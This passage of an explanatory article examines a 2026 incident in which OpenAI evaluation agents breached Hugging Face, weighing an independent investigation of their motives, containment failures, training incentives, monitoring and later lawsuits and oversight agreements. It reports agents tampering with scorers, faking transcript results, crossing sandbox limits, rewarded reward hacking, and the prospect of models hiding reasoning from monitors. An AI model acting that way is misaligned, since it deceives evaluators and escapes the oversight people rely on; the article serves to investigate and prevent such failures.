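OpenAI's first account, on July 21, described models intent on obtaining test solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked. They had AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When asked to choose a single main motive for each agent, the analysts chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions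 or records for about 30.

These labels are fairly weak evidence. The investigators had no time to check them closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If a quarter of the agents in the larger group belonged in the smaller one, the groups would be the same size. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

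The agents' actions are more convincing evidence. They could already produce the right flag, and many were sure that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. In the day and a half before the attack, most of the activity on the board went into swapping the target programs, altering transcripts or tampering with the scorer. The theft of grading code on July 19 fits the same motive, although it fell outside the dates OpenAI set for the investigation. But records of how other agents had done on the test could have served both purposes, and OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions.

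The investigators had good access by the standards of the field. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. Their first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they got a nearly complete set on their third visit. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from what they published, but they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

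### Which results still count

A pass in this evaluation shows only that an agent submitted the right flag, and OpenAI wanted to know much more than that. The investigators did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so the number of false passes is unclear. Failures are also hard to interpret. An agent may have failed because its task was impossible, because it held back a correct flag for fear of disqualification, or because it ruined its own run in an experiment for the group.

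The most credible passes come from agents that never used the board and whose transcripts show them breaking in through the intended weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so there may be many such passes. Agents had also taken control of the package service during an ExploitGym run in late June, so earlier scores need the same check.

The two accounts disagree about whether the transcripts are reliable. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they think a grader that checked the agents' methods would have read transcripts like these. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. They think agents probably hadn't moved on to fakes that leave no trace, because they would expect to have seen some intermediate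 attempts.

An evaluator could deliberately include a few impossible tasks, since a pass on one would expose cheating. The drawback is that impossible tasks are what led these agents to look for a way to cheat.

### Containment, incentives or an invitation

OpenAI's security staff had several chances to stop the agents, which supports the view that the incident was a failure of containment. An internal team saw the message board in late May, and the leaders who handled the July crash did not grasp its significance. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped agents from trying to cheat. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI's sandboxes. OpenAI reports that its models and another lab's exceeded the limits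 of a test that the UK's AI Security Institute began on July 25.

There is good evidence that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward. In the evaluation, agents with impossible tasks then had nothing to lose by breaking the rules, because they would score zero whether they worked honestly or were disqualified.

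An evaluator could change this by giving some credit for reporting that a task is impossible. But if the credit were a fifth of that for a pass and the evaluator couldn't check the claim, an agent would score higher on average by reporting as impossible any task it had less than a 20% chance of solving. Individual scores also don't explain everything the agents did. Many shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, perhaps because OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate.

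The third reading is that the task invited the attack, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and removed safeguards that discourage it. Later tests give this some support, as OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. But the original instructions limited the agents to one weakness, and many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other refused to take part. A few considered alerting a person, but none did.

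Incentives are the most complete explanation, because they account for agents that knew the limits and crossed them anyway. The impossible tasks largely determined which agents looked for a way to cheat, and weak containment determined how much damage those agents could do.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, restricted access to the main model and related versions, and removed the package service from its sandboxes. It is adding separate layers of network isolation so that a single flaw no longer lets a model get out. It also plans to train models not to exploit graders and to set thresholds for stopping a training run when a model misbehaves.

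Wider monitoring of models' written reasoning during training and evaluation is the change most directly relevant to scoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This depends on agents continuing to reason openly. The July agents worked hard to disguise their actions but made no effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Future models may learn from published accounts of the incident that someone reads the reasoning. Penalising whatever the monitor catches could also teach models to evade the monitor, as Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to evade its tampering detector.

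### The lawsuit and the European inquiries

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI had already outlined a possible defence in its technical report, where it blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and said that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the behaviour. The first point is hard to reconcile with the warnings in May and June, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The second is a weaker defence than it seems, because OpenAI chose to run the test without those safeguards.

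By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research of this kind. If they are right, the law could leave the most dangerous stage of development uncovered, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack.

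### Assessors inside the laboratories

Soon after the incident, METR urged AI companies to log such cases and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

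An assessor already there in May might have connected the message board with the later alerts, which OpenAI's own teams failed to do. Permanent access should also help with the problem Wijk and colleagues faced when they had to request transcripts in batches. But assessors will still depend on records that agents may have altered, and will need AI models to read most of the material because there is so much of it.

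Independent investigators also work within limits that the company has agreed to. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI's terms for that investigation as too restrictive, and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. The commenter suggested that legislators consider requiring this after serious incidents if companies won't grant it voluntarily.
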